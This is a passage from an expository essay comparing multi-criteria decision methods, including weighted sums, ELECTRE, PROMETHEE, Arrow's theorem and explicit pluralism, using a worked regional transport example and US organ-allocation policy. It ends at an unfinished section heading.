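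*Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (2010), a research paper for the United Nations Development Programme, proposed the geometric mean as a more sensible way to combine the three components of the Human Development Index. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the purpose was to stop treating the components as perfect substitutes.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. In an invented example, a poor country scores 0.5 for health, 0.5 for education and 0.1 for income, while a rich one scores 0.9 on all three. Under the old formula, raising health by 0.01 adds 0.0033 to either country's index. Under the new one, it adds 0.0033 in the rich country but only 0.0019 in the poor one,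 because a low income score reduces the effect of gains in health and education.

In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, published by New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), a defender of the index replied that people should judge a method by its principles, not by which region it makes look bad. A rejoinder, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), accepted that perfect substitution had been a dubious assumption but showed that the new formula alone sharply lowered the figures for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

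Lower figures alone don't prove much, because a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, and the gap grows as the numbers become more uneven. The ranking of countries also hardly changed (the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.999). Ravallion's objection about trade-offs is stronger. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, answers that some complementarity reflects the importance of balanced development and doesn't undermine the priority that lives in poor countries should have. This reasonably defends an index that describes how a whole country is doing. It wouldn't justify using the index to choose between health programmes, because the same improvement in health would count for less in the invented poor country than in the rich one.

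### ELECTRE: a vote with a veto

The French analyst Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed ELECTRE in the 1960s, after they ran into trouble with weighted sums in consulting work. It is the best-known outranking method, which means that it compares options in pairs and doesn't give them scores. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, describes the oldest version, ELECTRE I. For any two options x and y, it tests the claim that x is at least as good as y:

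1. *Concordance.* Add up the weights of the criteria on which x equals or beats y, and divide by the total of all weights. The result has to reach a chosen threshold.
2. *Discordance.* Look at the criteria on which y beats x. If y leads by more than a set amount on any of them, that criterion vetoes the claim.
3. *Outranking.* If the claim passes both tests, x outranks y.
4. *Kernel.* Find a shortlist in which no option outranks another, and which contains, for every option left out, at least one that outranks it.

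Suppose the region gives its criteria equal weights, sets the concordance threshold at 0.6 and puts the veto at 60 points. Six of the twelve possible claims fail at once, because at most one criterion supports them. The other six are:

| Claim | Criteria in favour | Concordance | Largest loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B outranks A | Environment, social | 0.67 | 70 (economy) | Fails: veto |
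| B outranks C | Environment, social | 0.67 | 30 (economy) | Holds |
| B outranks D | Environment, social | 0.67 | 25 (economy) | Holds |
| C outranks A | Environment, social | 0.67 | 40 (economy) | Holds |
| C outranks D | All three | 1.00 | None | Holds |
| A outranks D | Economy, social | 0.67 | 25 (environment) | Holds |

Nothing outranks the railway, so it belongs to the kernel. It outranks the buses and the small road scheme, so they drop out. Only the buses outrank the road, and they are no longer on the shortlist, so the road joins the railway in the kernel.

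The road stays on the shortlist even though the buses outrank it, because the shortlist has to contain something at least as good as each option it leaves out. If the region dropped the road, only the railway would remain, and the veto rules out the railway as an acceptable substitute for a road that earns 70 million pounds more. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes a simpler rule, which keeps only the options that outrank something and that nothing outranks. On the same six results, this rule would shortlist only the railway.

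The department also says that outranking downgrades options with a very bad result. But in the region's case, the kernel keeps the two policies with the worst single scores among A, B and C, and drops the third, which has no very bad score. A veto stops the railway from beating the road but removes neither. People who want to exclude policies with terrible results need to set a floor, or minimum acceptable score.

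#### Weights as votes

ELECTRE uses weights as votes, whereas a weighted sum uses them as exchange rates between criteria. The environment gets one-third of the vote whether a policy wins there by 1,000 tonnes or 50,000. If the region changed the environmental scale so that one point stood for 2,000 tonnes, the votes would stay the same, and it would only have to restate its veto threshold in the new points.

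As a result, exact weights matter less. Bouyssou explains that only the winning coalitions count, meaning the groups of criteria whose votes together reach the threshold. If economy, environment and social benefit had 40, 25 and 35 percent of the votes, any two of them would still win and none could win alone, so the kernel would be the same. In the equally weighted sum, by contrast, moving 2.4 points of weight changed the winner. But the result can change abruptly when a coalition falls below the threshold. With votes of 45, 25 and 30 percent, environment and social benefit together reach only 55 percent. The railway then no longer outranks the buses, and A, B and C all make the shortlist.

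Ignoring the size of a win can give small differences too much influence. The buses outrank the road only because they connect 500 more households. Later versions of ELECTRE address this with two more thresholds. A difference below the indifference threshold doesn't count, one above the preference threshold counts in full, and one in between counts in part.

*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) illustrates these thresholds with two options on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. A weighted sum puts the first ahead, 8.125 to 8.100, but raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order. With an indifference threshold of 1 and a preference threshold of 2, that change has no effect. Both before and after it, the claim that the first option is at least as good as the second has a concordance of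 0.75, and the opposite claim has 0.90 (the paper prints 0.80, but the four parts it lists add up to 0.90).

The thresholds can also hide real differences. Suppose the region treats gaps of up to 5 points as ties. The buses beat the small road scheme by exactly 5 points on both economy and environment, so both gaps count as ties. The small scheme therefore gets both votes and outranks the buses, while the buses still outrank it. The method then counts the two as equally good, although the buses are better on every criterion.

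### PROMETHEE: counting the size of a win, up to a point

Jean-Pierre Brans introduced PROMETHEE in 1982. It converts the difference between two options on each criterion into a degree of preference from 0 to 1, using a curve that the analyst chooses for that criterion. For example, a simple curve might rise in a straight line and level off at 40 points, so that a lead of 10 counts as 0.25 and any lead of 40 or more counts as 1. A weighted average of these degrees across the criteria then shows how strongly one option is preferable to the other.

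An option's positive flow is its average degree of preference over the others. Its negative flow is the others' average degree of preference over it, and its net flow is the difference. With the 40-point curve and equal weights, the region gets:

| Option | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: rail line | 0.458 | 0.264 | 0.194 |
| A: road widening | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.083 |
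| C: bus network | 0.278 | 0.236 | 0.042 |
| D: small road scheme | 0.139 | 0.458 | −0.319 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one option above another only if neither flow contradicts that order. It ranks the railway above the road, and every other option above the small scheme. The buses have a lower positive flow than the railway and the road but the lowest negative flow, so the method leaves them unranked against both. PROMETHEE II ranks by net flow and always gives a complete order, here B, A, C, D.

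If the curve levels off at 20 points instead of 40, the buses move past the road into second place. The levelling off limits how much a large win can help, but it also limits how much a large loss can hurt, so a loss of 70 points counts no more than one of 40. PROMETHEE has no veto, so enough wins elsewhere can still make up for any loss.

### What Arrow's theorem means for criteria

Treating criteria as voters brings in an old problem about elections. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 about rules that combine the rankings of several voters into one group ranking. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

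- It gives a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter ranks x above y, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Now replace the voters with criteria. Each column of the performance table orders the policies, and the method has to combine these orders. The second condition then says that a policy that wins on every criterion must rank higher. A dictator is a criterion that always gets its way. The theorem applies just as before, so every method has to give something up:

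| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Lexical priority | The ban on dictators, because the first criterion overrules all the others |
| ELECTRE I | A complete ranking without cycles |
| PROMETHEE II | The third condition, because net flows depend on the other options |
| Weighted sum, worst score, geometric mean | The third condition, because they use the scores and not just the order in each column |

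A weighted sum on fixed scales still orders two policies without regard to any other policy, but the order depends on how far apart the two are. Voters in Arrow's theorem don't provide that information, because they only rank the options. Using it requires exchange rates between values, which supporters of outranking want to avoid.

Simple majority voting shows what goes wrong without that information. Suppose another region is comparing three projects:

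| Project | Economy | Environment | Social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Tram | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Ferry | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The tram beats the tunnel on environment and social benefit. The tunnel beats the ferry on economy and environment. The ferry beats the tram on economy and social benefit. Each project therefore loses to another by two criteria to one, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox. ELECTRE I handles such a cycle by merging its members and treating them as one option, which avoids imposing a ranking the comparisons don't support but doesn't help anyone choose among the three.

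Figueira and colleagues see no reason to require that majorities of criteria produce a consistent ranking. They cite a calculation that a cycle has a 50 percent chance of appearing with 25 voters and 11 candidates. That figure assumes random rankings, but rankings by criteria aren't random, since roads tend to do well on some criteria and railways on others. The four transport policies have no cycle, and a majority of criteria ranks them B, C, A, D.

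### Social multi-criteria evaluation

Even a perfect rule for combining columns wouldn't settle whose concerns the columns represent. The economist Giuseppe Munda, who helped develop the idea of weak comparability, separates two problems in "Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation" (SMCE; Munda, 2002). *Technical incommensurability* arises because hydrologists, economists and ecologists describe the same project in different and equally valid ways. *Social incommensurability* arises because people in a democracy hold different legitimate values, so better models can't remove it, although they may help with the technical kind.

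In Munda's work in Sicily, a team planning for droughts in Palermo struggled to find a common language until it set out its options and criteria in a table. The hydrologists then defined the options, and other specialists worked out the effects on company finances, hygiene and river life.

In a study of a possible ski development in the Catalan Pyrenees, people near the site expected more tourists and income, while conservationists in Barcelona opposed the project. Whether the plan looked desirable depended on how far from the mountain the researchers drew the study's boundary. Some villagers wouldn't speak openly in focus groups, partly because they worked for a hotel owner who wanted the development, so the team added anonymous questionnaires and private interviews.

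Munda therefore opposes taking weights directly from participants. Focus groups aren't representative, powerful people can dominate them, and some of those affected can't attend. Munda proposes deriving the weights from a few clear ethical positions, treating the weights as votes, and publishing the ranking each position produces. The region could compare four positions, one that gives every criterion equal votes and three that each give half the votes to a different criterion. With the thresholds used above, the kernel is A and B in three of the four cases. The buses join the kernel only when the economy gets half the votes, because the railway's wins on environment and social benefit then don't give it enough votes to outrank the buses.

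Researchers still choose the ethical positions, so their influence moves to that choice. Munda admits that the Pyrenees team had long discussions about limiting the bias of members with strong ecological convictions, and relies on openness to address it. Openness is better than presenting one set of weights as the public's view, but it doesn't give the researchers a mandate to choose the positions.

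Munda also argues that vetoes protect minorities whose concerns carry little weight, but this depends on the veto threshold. The region's social scores run only from 20 to 50, so a veto that requires a 60-point gap can never protect the households that need access to work. A social veto at a gap of 25 points, or 2,500 households, would block the claim that a policy connecting 2,000 households is at least as good as one connecting 5,000.

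### Three criticisms of outranking

#### Arbitrary thresholds

The Department for Communities and Local Government's main concern about outranking is that it depends on rather arbitrary thresholds. In its manual's worked example, with ten options and six criteria, the thresholds start at the average concordance and discordance and then tighten in steps of 10 percent, a pattern the department calls essentially arbitrary. Two options remain at the end, and the department says choosing between them requires another technique.

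Bouyssou suggests finding a veto threshold by asking officials about imaginary options. A facilitator could describe a railway that beats a road on environment and access but earns 20 million pounds against the road's 90 million. If officials refuse to call the railway at least as good as the road, the facilitator raises its income until they agree. If they agree at 30 million, the veto threshold lies just above a gap of 60 million.

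Figueira and colleagues go further and deny that such thresholds have a "true value" to discover. They say analysts and decision-makers build them together to explore the problem. This reply is partly fair, since people who can't rank two options don't have exact exchange rates in their heads either. But it makes testing the thresholds essential, which is easy in the region's case. With equal votes and a concordance threshold of 0.6, the shortlist is the railway alone if the veto threshold is above 70 points, the road and the railway if it is between 30 and 70, and A, B and C if it is below 30. Every shortlist includes the railway and excludes the small road scheme, so officials only need to argue about the other two options.

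#### Dependence on the other options

Weighted sums can reverse a ranking when analysts rescale the columns after deleting an option. Outranking can do so even on fixed scales. Suppose the region shortlists the road and the railway, and the railway then turns out to be impossible to build. Without the railway, nothing outranks the buses, and they outrank both the road and the small scheme. The new kernel is therefore the bus network alone, and the road drops out although nothing about it has changed.

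Another weakness of the department's version is that it measures each loss against the largest gap between any two options in the table. The railway's 70-million-pound loss to the road equals the whole range of incomes, so its discordance is 1. Adding a motorway that earned 150 million pounds but did nothing for the climate or for access would widen the range to 130 million and cut the railway's discordance to 0.54. With a limit of 0.6, the railway would then outrank the road. Setting the veto at a fixed amount in pounds avoids this.

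Figueira and colleagues reply that reversals are natural when a method compares options in pairs, and that they usefully show when a result is fragile. They also point to ELECTRE Tri, which avoids the problem by comparing each option with fixed standards and sorting it into categories, such as "advised after slight modifications". When a method produces a shortlist, knowing that the result is fragile helps only if officials rerun the analysis whenever an option drops out, instead of taking the next option on the old list.

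#### No score to set against cost

Public buyers often judge quality first and then ask whether a better bid is worth its higher price. Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, compares British practice to this kind of procurement because officials use multi-criteria analysis to assess performance and consider cost only in the final step. ELECTRE doesn't provide a quality score for that step. Figueira and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people who need scores to use another method.

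The region could avoid this problem by making cost a fourth criterion. If the railway cost the most and all four criteria had equal weight, it would beat the buses on only two. Its concordance would fall to 0.5, and it would no longer outrank them. But this would happen whether the railway cost 1 million or 500 million pounds more, unless the region also set an indifference threshold or a veto for cost. Figueira and colleagues say that ELECTRE works best with more than five criteria, and with only three or four, a single criterion can have too much influence on the result.

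The zero on a weighted sum's scale is arbitrary, so dividing a policy's points by its cost produces a meaningless ratio. Officials can instead ask whether the extra benefits of one policy justify its extra cost over another. If the railway cost 200 million pounds more to build than the buses, they would have to decide whether 40,000 more tonnes a year and 500 more households were worth both that sum and 30 million pounds of yearly income.

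## Can a decision be made without an overall score?

Officials can compare two policies without giving either a total score by weighing one policy's extra benefits against its extra cost. Explicit pluralism makes this a procedure in which the decision-maker has to defend the trade-off in words.

### The procedure

The region could go about it like this:

1. *Remove dominated options.* The small road scheme (D) goes, because the bus network (C) dominates it.
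2. *Show the frontier.* The analysts present the road widening (A), the rail line (B) and the buses in pounds, tonnes and households instead of points.
3. *Apply agreed floors.* Suppose the council decided before seeing any results that no policy may score below 15 on any criterion. This removes the road.
4. *State the remaining trade-off.* Compared with the buses, the railway avoids 40,000 more tonnes a year and connects 500 more households, but brings in 30 million pounds less income.
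5. *Decide and give reasons.* The council picks one and explains why the gain is worth the loss.

Analysts can apply the floors before or after removing dominated options. If an option fails a floor, every option it dominates fails it too, so the same options remain either way.

The procedure is most likely to go wrong at the last step. "After weighing all the factors, the council prefers the railway" isn't a reason, because nobody could show it to be mistaken. If the council instead says that the region would exceed a legal limit on emissions without the railway, an opponent can check whether the limit exists and whether the region could meet it more cheaply. If the region could choose the buses and buy the other 40,000 tonnes of cuts elsewhere at 250 pounds a tonne, the council would have to argue that connecting 500 more households is worth 40,000 pounds a year each.

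### When is it worth keeping the values apart?

*Which Methods Are Useful to Justify Public Policies?* (Hirsch Hadorn, 2021) compares three kinds of method. Cost-benefit analysis measures everything on one dimension, usually money, and ranks options by the result. Multi-criteria analysis measures several dimensions and merges them into one ranking. Non-aggregate indicator systems measure many dimensions without merging them.

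Hirsch Hadorn judges a method by whether it is relevant, meaning it can represent what is at stake, and practicable, meaning people can carry it out and use the result. Cost-benefit analysis is the easiest of the three methods to use, but it is relevant only where a single measure captures what matters. Multi-criteria analysis covers more, but combining the results for different criteria is demanding and can hide a poor result behind good ones. This criticism fits weighted sums better than ELECTRE, which Hirsch Hadorn puts in the same group even though its veto limits how far good results can make up for a poor one.

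Separate indicators show conflicts that a single environmental score would conceal. Hirsch Hadorn cites a 2012 comparison which found that electric cars, running on European electricity of the time, had 10 to 24 percent less effect on the climate than petrol or diesel cars over 150,000 kilometres. But making them could cause much more toxic pollution and use up more metal.

The drawback is the number of indicators. Switzerland tracks sustainable development with 73 indicators on 12 subjects, and reports whether each is moving in the right direction. This works well for finding where a new policy is needed, which is the use Hirsch Hadorn recommends, but badly for choosing between policies, because with so many indicators hardly any option dominates another. If a coin toss decided which of two options did better on each indicator, a given option would have a 1 in 8 chance of winning on all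 of them with three indicators, and a 1 in 131,072 chance with the 17 that Switzerland singles out as key. Real indicators often move together, so the true odds are better. Hirsch Hadorn still concludes that looking for dominance makes sense only with a handful of indicators, and that analysts have to justify which ones they pick.

Explicit pluralism suits the region by this test, because people care about the three criteria for different reasons and there are few enough options for a council to discuss each trade-off.

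### A range of weights instead of one set

Councillors who can't agree on weights may still agree on limits. Suppose they drop the floor, so that the road is back in the running, and allow each weight to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. These are the totals at three points in that range:

| Weights (economy, environment, social) | A: road | B: railway | C: buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
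| One third each | 46.7 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 35.0 | 59.0 | 43.5 |

The road has the highest total under some permitted weights and the railway under others. The buses never have the highest total, but neither the road nor the railway beats them under all permitted weights, because the buses total more than the railway in the top row and more than the road in the bottom row.

The economist Amartya Sen calls an option maximal if no alternative is better. If "better" means having a higher total on every permitted set of weights, all three policies are maximal and the council may choose any of them. (If the council permitted all positive weights, the maximal options would be exactly the Pareto frontier.) The buses fail a stricter test proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, called V-admissibility, which requires an option to be best on at least one permitted set of weights.

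The argument for Levi's test is that some other option is better than the buses under any weights the council considers reasonable. Even tossing a coin between the road and the railway looks better than choosing the buses, since the point halfway between those two beats the buses.

But a region that builds only one project can't reach the halfway point, and people who object to the buses can't agree on what the council should have built instead. Choosing the buses also limits the size of a mistake, because across the permitted range they are never more than 15.5 points behind the winner, while the railway can be 18 points behind and the road 24.

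The right test depends on what the range of weights represents. The council may think one set of weights is correct but be unsure which. If it wants the highest expected total, it should then average the sets it thinks possible. That average is also a permitted set, so the buses lose. But if the range represents two camps of councillors, one holding the weights in the table's top row and the other those in the bottom row, the buses are both camps' second choice and a natural compromise. Levi's test would rule out the buses before the camps could discuss them, as would software that searches only by changing the weights.

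The limits on the weights need as much scrutiny as the test. If the council narrowed them to between 0.3 and 0.4, the railway would beat the buses on every permitted set of weights, so Sen's test would also rule out the buses. If the council kept the original limits but used the floor of 15 points to rule out the road first, the buses would be best for some weights and would pass both tests.

### Rules for sharing out donated livers

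Researchers have used a frontier to inform a much harder choice, the rule that determines which patients in the United States are offered a deceased donor's liver first. Giving priority to the sickest patients in the country means flying more livers long distances, while giving priority to patients near the donor makes access depend on where people live.

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, present the results of a study published in 2020. They simulated different versions of seven schemes with American records from 2010 and 2011, and ran each version 20 times. Some schemes divide the country into districts, and others draw circles around the donor's hospital. One has no boundaries for most patients, and ranks them by

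score = MELD − λ × distance.

MELD is a standard measure of how sick a liver patient is, with higher numbers for sicker patients. Policymakers choose λ, the weight given to distance. Suppose one patient has a MELD of 30 and is 50 miles from the donor, and another has a MELD of 36 and is 450 miles away. The sicker patient comes first if λ is below 0.015, because 6 extra MELD points then count for more than 400 extra miles. Setting λ to zero ignores distance.

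For each version, Bertsimas and colleagues report deaths, travel distances, the share of livers flown, and gaps between patients of different ages, genders, races and places. They don't combine these results or name a winner, which leaves the choice to transplant policymakers. The formula with λ is itself a weighted sum, but it ranks patients rather than policies. Policymakers can choose λ by comparing how each value affects deaths, flights and fairness, without combining those effects into a total.

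#### What American policy has done since

In February 2020 the United States replaced its regional boundaries for allocating livers with acuity circles, one of the seven schemes. Acuity circles combine distance from the donor's hospital with bands of MELD scores. Critics object that the circles ignore population. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* points out that a circle of 150 nautical miles centred on Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while one centred on Salt Lake City covers mostly thinly populated land.

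In 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant policy, decided to move every organ, starting with lungs, to "continuous distribution", a weighted sum that ranks patients without hard boundaries. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes how Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues helped the lung committee choose the weights. Committees used to simulate one proposal after another, and the rules for kidneys took a decade and well over 30 simulated options. Papalexopoulos and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict the slow simulator's results, so that an optimiser could quickly find the weights that gave, for example, the fewest deaths on the waiting list for a given limit on travel. Repeating this with different limits produces a trade-off curve between deaths and travel. The committee based its weights for travel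 and for children's priority on critical points in this analysis.

The new lung rule took effect on 9 March 2023. The researchers' own simulations predicted about 20 percent fewer deaths on the waiting list, and independent simulations predicted 40 percent fewer. The rule gave 25 percent of the points to survival on the waiting list, 25 to survival after a transplant, 25 to children and past living donors, 15 to patients who are biologically hard to match, and 10 to "placement efficiency", which favours shorter distances.

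The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, was concerned that organs were going to patients out of order on the list. In July 2025 it paused new work on continuous distribution until OPTN made progress on this problem, according to HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025). The pause delayed a planned weighted score for livers. HRSA also linked the rise in out-of-order lung offers to the 2023 rule, and OPTN's board considered giving more weight to distance.

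The lung committee had in effect set a floor. On 13 November, its chair repeated that the committee would not endorse any policy that raised deaths on the waiting list (OPTN, 2025). A week later, the committee told the board that it was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the rule at all, partly because out-of-order offers were already falling. If the board insisted, the committee thought the most responsible choice was 15 percent for placement efficiency with a new distance scale, because its rushed modelling showed more deaths at higher percentages. The board approved the increase by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025, meeting summary).

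The change took effect in May 2026 and will lapse after a year unless the board adopts it permanently. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows that every other part of the score shrank in proportion, for example from 25 percent to 23.6 percent. The increase of five percentage points gives placement efficiency about 59 percent more weight relative to survival than before, even without counting the new distance scale.

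In February 2026, after the change was approved but before it took effect, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked for the reasons behind it. They argued that the committee's own modelling showed more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The board's summary gives the purpose of the change, which is to reduce out-of-order offers, and lists the modelled effects, including a remaining risk to short patients. The weights are public to four decimal places, but the summary doesn't explain why shorter journeys were worth that risk.

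### Testing options against many futures

A frontier is only as good as the forecasts behind it. Many-objective robust decision making is a method for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely different futures are. Joseph Kasprzyk, Robert Lempert and colleagues introduced it in 2013 in a study of water supply in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas. It works roughly like this:

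1. Analysts and officials list the actions they could take, the things they are unsure about and the outcomes they care about, and build a model that connects them.
2. A search algorithm generates options, keeps those that no other option dominates, alters and recombines them, and repeats this many times. It needs no weights.
3. The analysts rerun each surviving option in thousands of different futures.
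4. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
5. Officials choose an option, or go back and design one that avoids the weakness.

Suppose the region tests the railway and the buses this way, and counts a result below 15 points on any criterion as a failure. If drivers switch to electric cars quickly, each journey that moves to public transport avoids less carbon. If the local economy is weak, both schemes bring in less income. The buses fail if their carbon saving drops by more than 62.5 percent, and the railway fails if its income drops by more than 25 percent. The main risk is therefore a quick switch to electric cars for the buses and a weak local economy for the railway. Officials can investigate both risks before they commit any money.

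The share of futures in which each option fails depends on the range of futures the analysts choose. If they spread their futures evenly over drops of up to 80 percent in carbon savings and up to 40 percent in income, the buses fail in about 22 percent of the futures and the railway in about 38 percent. If they limit the drop in income to 30 percent, the railway fails in about 17 percent and looks safer than the buses. These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely. Ranking the options by them would bring back an overall score, and the analysts' choice of range would affect the ranking as weights do.

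### Does choosing bring the weights back?

Keeping values separate may only postpone the problem of choosing between options. For example, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes measuring social value on several dimensions, with critical thresholds that no gain elsewhere can offset. But several options may pass every threshold, and someone would still have to choose one.

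Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that an AI system that keeps a frontier of options, instead of maximising one number, must still select a single point on that frontier when it acts. It can use an implicit weighting, which reintroduces a common measure without disclosing it. It can choose arbitrarily, but then there is no basis for saying it follows anyone's values. Or it can ask a person each time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. Spizzirri adds that asking people also raises the old philosophical problem that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.

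The objection also applies to councils, because a region that chooses the railway over the buses has made a trade-off even if no one states how much one value is worth relative to another.

But one trade sets only a lower limit on what these tonnes and households are together worth to this region. It doesn't give a general exchange rate that would also value the next 40,000 tonnes, or the same tonnes in a region with high unemployment. If the council picks the buses from the full frontier, the choice doesn't even reveal a hidden set of weights, because no weights rank the buses first. Some other formulas do, such as the geometric mean, but a critic can construct a formula to fit any single choice, so the fit doesn't show that the council relied on it.

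When the council gives reasons for a decision, it commits itself to applying them consistently. If it builds the railway because it has no cheaper way to meet a legal limit on emissions, it should decide the same way when that situation comes up again, or explain what is different. It has not committed itself in cases where cheaper ways to cut emissions are available. Judges build up case law in much the same way, one reasoned decision at a time, without assigning each right a numerical value.

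An arbitrary choice is also less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. If the railway and the buses are a hard choice, a council can toss a coin between them without ignoring its values, because it has already used those values to rule out the other two policies and they don't settle which of the remaining two to choose.

Spizzirri's case is much stronger for decisions that systems make thousands of times. *The Specification Trap* uses the example of content moderation, where a system has to balance free expression against users' safety. Nobody can write out reasons for every post or every allocation of a donated lung, so these decisions need a rule, which will usually contain exchange rates between values. People can still choose the rule by looking at a frontier and giving reasons, as they can with a transport policy that a region adopts once in many years. Elected councillors have the authority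 to decide, so they don't need to infer what they ought to do from records of past choices. An AI system trained on their past decisions doesn't have that authority, so if it highlights one point on the frontier, somebody who does has to take responsibility for the trade-off.

Gunton (2018) makes a similar distinction for policy evaluation in *A Pluralistic Evaluation Framework*, and wants tools that help people exercise judgement and make clear what algorithms can't decide.

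### Overload, inconsistency and manipulation

Judgement has its own weaknesses. Hirsch Hadorn warns that separate results can overwhelm officials and the public, and suggests reporting only selected indicators. This helps, but leaving out an indicator has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. It is safer to leave out indicators on which the remaining options hardly differ. Judgement also gets harder as the number of options grows. Three options give three pairs to compare, but ten give 45, which is too many for a council to discuss properly.

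Hirsch Hadorn also suggests taking some decisions in stages. A government can improve one result at a time while keeping the others above their thresholds, and adjust its plans as forecasts change. The region could add bus routes this way, but building a railway in stages would be harder.

Inconsistency is a more serious problem, because a council without shared exchange rates is vulnerable to the value leakage that Herlitz describes. It could limit the damage by keeping a public register of its trade-offs. Before each decision, analysts would look up what the council had given up, or refused to give up, for similar gains, and councillors would have to explain any departure. If the figures kept converging, the council would be close to having an exchange rate, and it might as well adopt one for routine decisions.

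It is also easier to invent reasons for a decision than to invent a total score. A council leader who wants a station in their own district can find a respectable argument for the railway afterwards, and opponents have no calculation to redo. The region can make this harder by setting its floors before it sees the scores and publishing the frontier before the leader states a preference.

Neither precaution helps if somebody has already narrowed the list of options. Hirsch Hadorn describes a 2008 United Nations report on cutting greenhouse gases from livestock by changing what the animals eat. The report assumed that farmers should produce as much as before, so it did not consider keeping fewer animals. In 2013 the Swiss government decided to stop basing its farm subsidies on the number of animals and to limit that number instead.

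## How much does the method change which policy looks best?

The figures in the region's performance table have stayed the same throughout, but the winner has changed with the method:

| Method | First choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | B: rail line |
| Weighted sum, weights from the workshop | A: road widening |
| Money total, 250 pounds a tonne | A: road widening |
| Money total, weighted by income | C: bus network |
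| Floor of 30 points on every criterion | C: bus network |
| Highest worst score, or geometric mean | C: bus network |
| Economy above everything else | A: road widening |
| ELECTRE I | A and B, unranked |
| PROMETHEE II | B: rail line |
| Floor of 15 points, then a reasoned choice | B or C, as the council decides |

Every policy except the small road scheme (D) looks best under at least one method. But the region is invented and has unusually sharp contrasts, so this example can't show how often real governments face such reversals.

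### Several methods, one set of data

Researchers have often run several methods on the same real decision. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods Comparison* (2020) used five methods to compare sources of renewable energy for Latvia. Hydropower ranked first under TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE-GAIA, while solar panels ranked first under MULTIMOORA and COPRAS.

By contrast, five methods gave nearly the same ranking in *Comparative analysis of five widely-used multi-criteria decision-making methods to evaluate clean energy*, a study of the Chinese province of Jiangsu. It compared solar, wind, nuclear and biomass energy on 12 criteria, using a weighted sum, TOPSIS, ELECTRE, VIKOR and COPRAS. All five methods ranked solar first and wind second. ELECTRE tied nuclear and biomass, while the other four put nuclear third.

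Both studies used TOPSIS, VIKOR and COPRAS. The three methods gave consistent results in Jiangsu but not in Latvia, so knowing which methods an analyst used isn't enough to predict whether the results will conflict.

The best evidence that the method matters little comes from water management. Hajkowicz and Higgins (2008), in *A comparison of multiple criteria analysis techniques for water resource management*, took six published decisions, kept the scores and weights fixed, and ranked the options with five methods. They measured agreement with a coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all five rankings are identical:

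| Decision | Options | Criteria | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: city water and wastewater | 8 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Austria: projects on the Danube | 12 | 32 | 0.91 |
| Lebanon: national water plan | 5 | 11 | 1.00 |
| India: irrigation policy | 6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Brazil: use of two reservoirs | 12 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Thailand: irrigated farming | 10 | 7 | 1.00 |

In each of the six cases, every method ranked the same option first. Hajkowicz and Higgins conclude that analysts should worry less about which method they use and more about which criteria and options they include.

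However, some of this agreement was certain in advance. The version of PROMETHEE II in the study counts the full size of every lead, without levelling off. With n options, its score then simplifies to

net flow = (n ÷ (n − 1)) × (option's weighted total − average weighted total),

which always ranks the options exactly as a weighted sum does. Compromise programming, another of the five, measures how far each option falls short of the best result on each criterion. In its simplest form, the score is 1 minus the weighted total, so it gives the same ranking again. The study reports perfect correlations among these three methods in every case.

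The other two methods are a more independent test. The range of value method uses only the order of importance of the criteria, and Evamix treats ratings such as "good" or "poor" separately from measured quantities. They agreed less than any other pair, with a correlation of 0.29 in the Iranian case, but still ranked the same option first. None of the five methods has a floor or a veto, so the study can't show what happens when people refuse to let gains on some criteria make up for a terrible result on another. The Jiangsu study is more useful here because it includes ELECTRE.

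Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Comparing Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods for the Assessment of Flow Release Scenarios* (Vassoney, Mammoliti Mochet and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies, one of projects on the Danube and one of turbine manufacturers, in which changing the method made little difference to the ranking. *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods* (Nguyen, Pham and Vu, 2025) lists eight comparisons in which the methods performed alike and nine in which they didn't. For example, ten methods gave similar results for the design of power systems, while five methods for ranking types of biomass fell into two groups with different results. The list is only a selection, so it doesn't give a rate of reversal, but it shows that both outcomes are common.

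### The decision-making paradox

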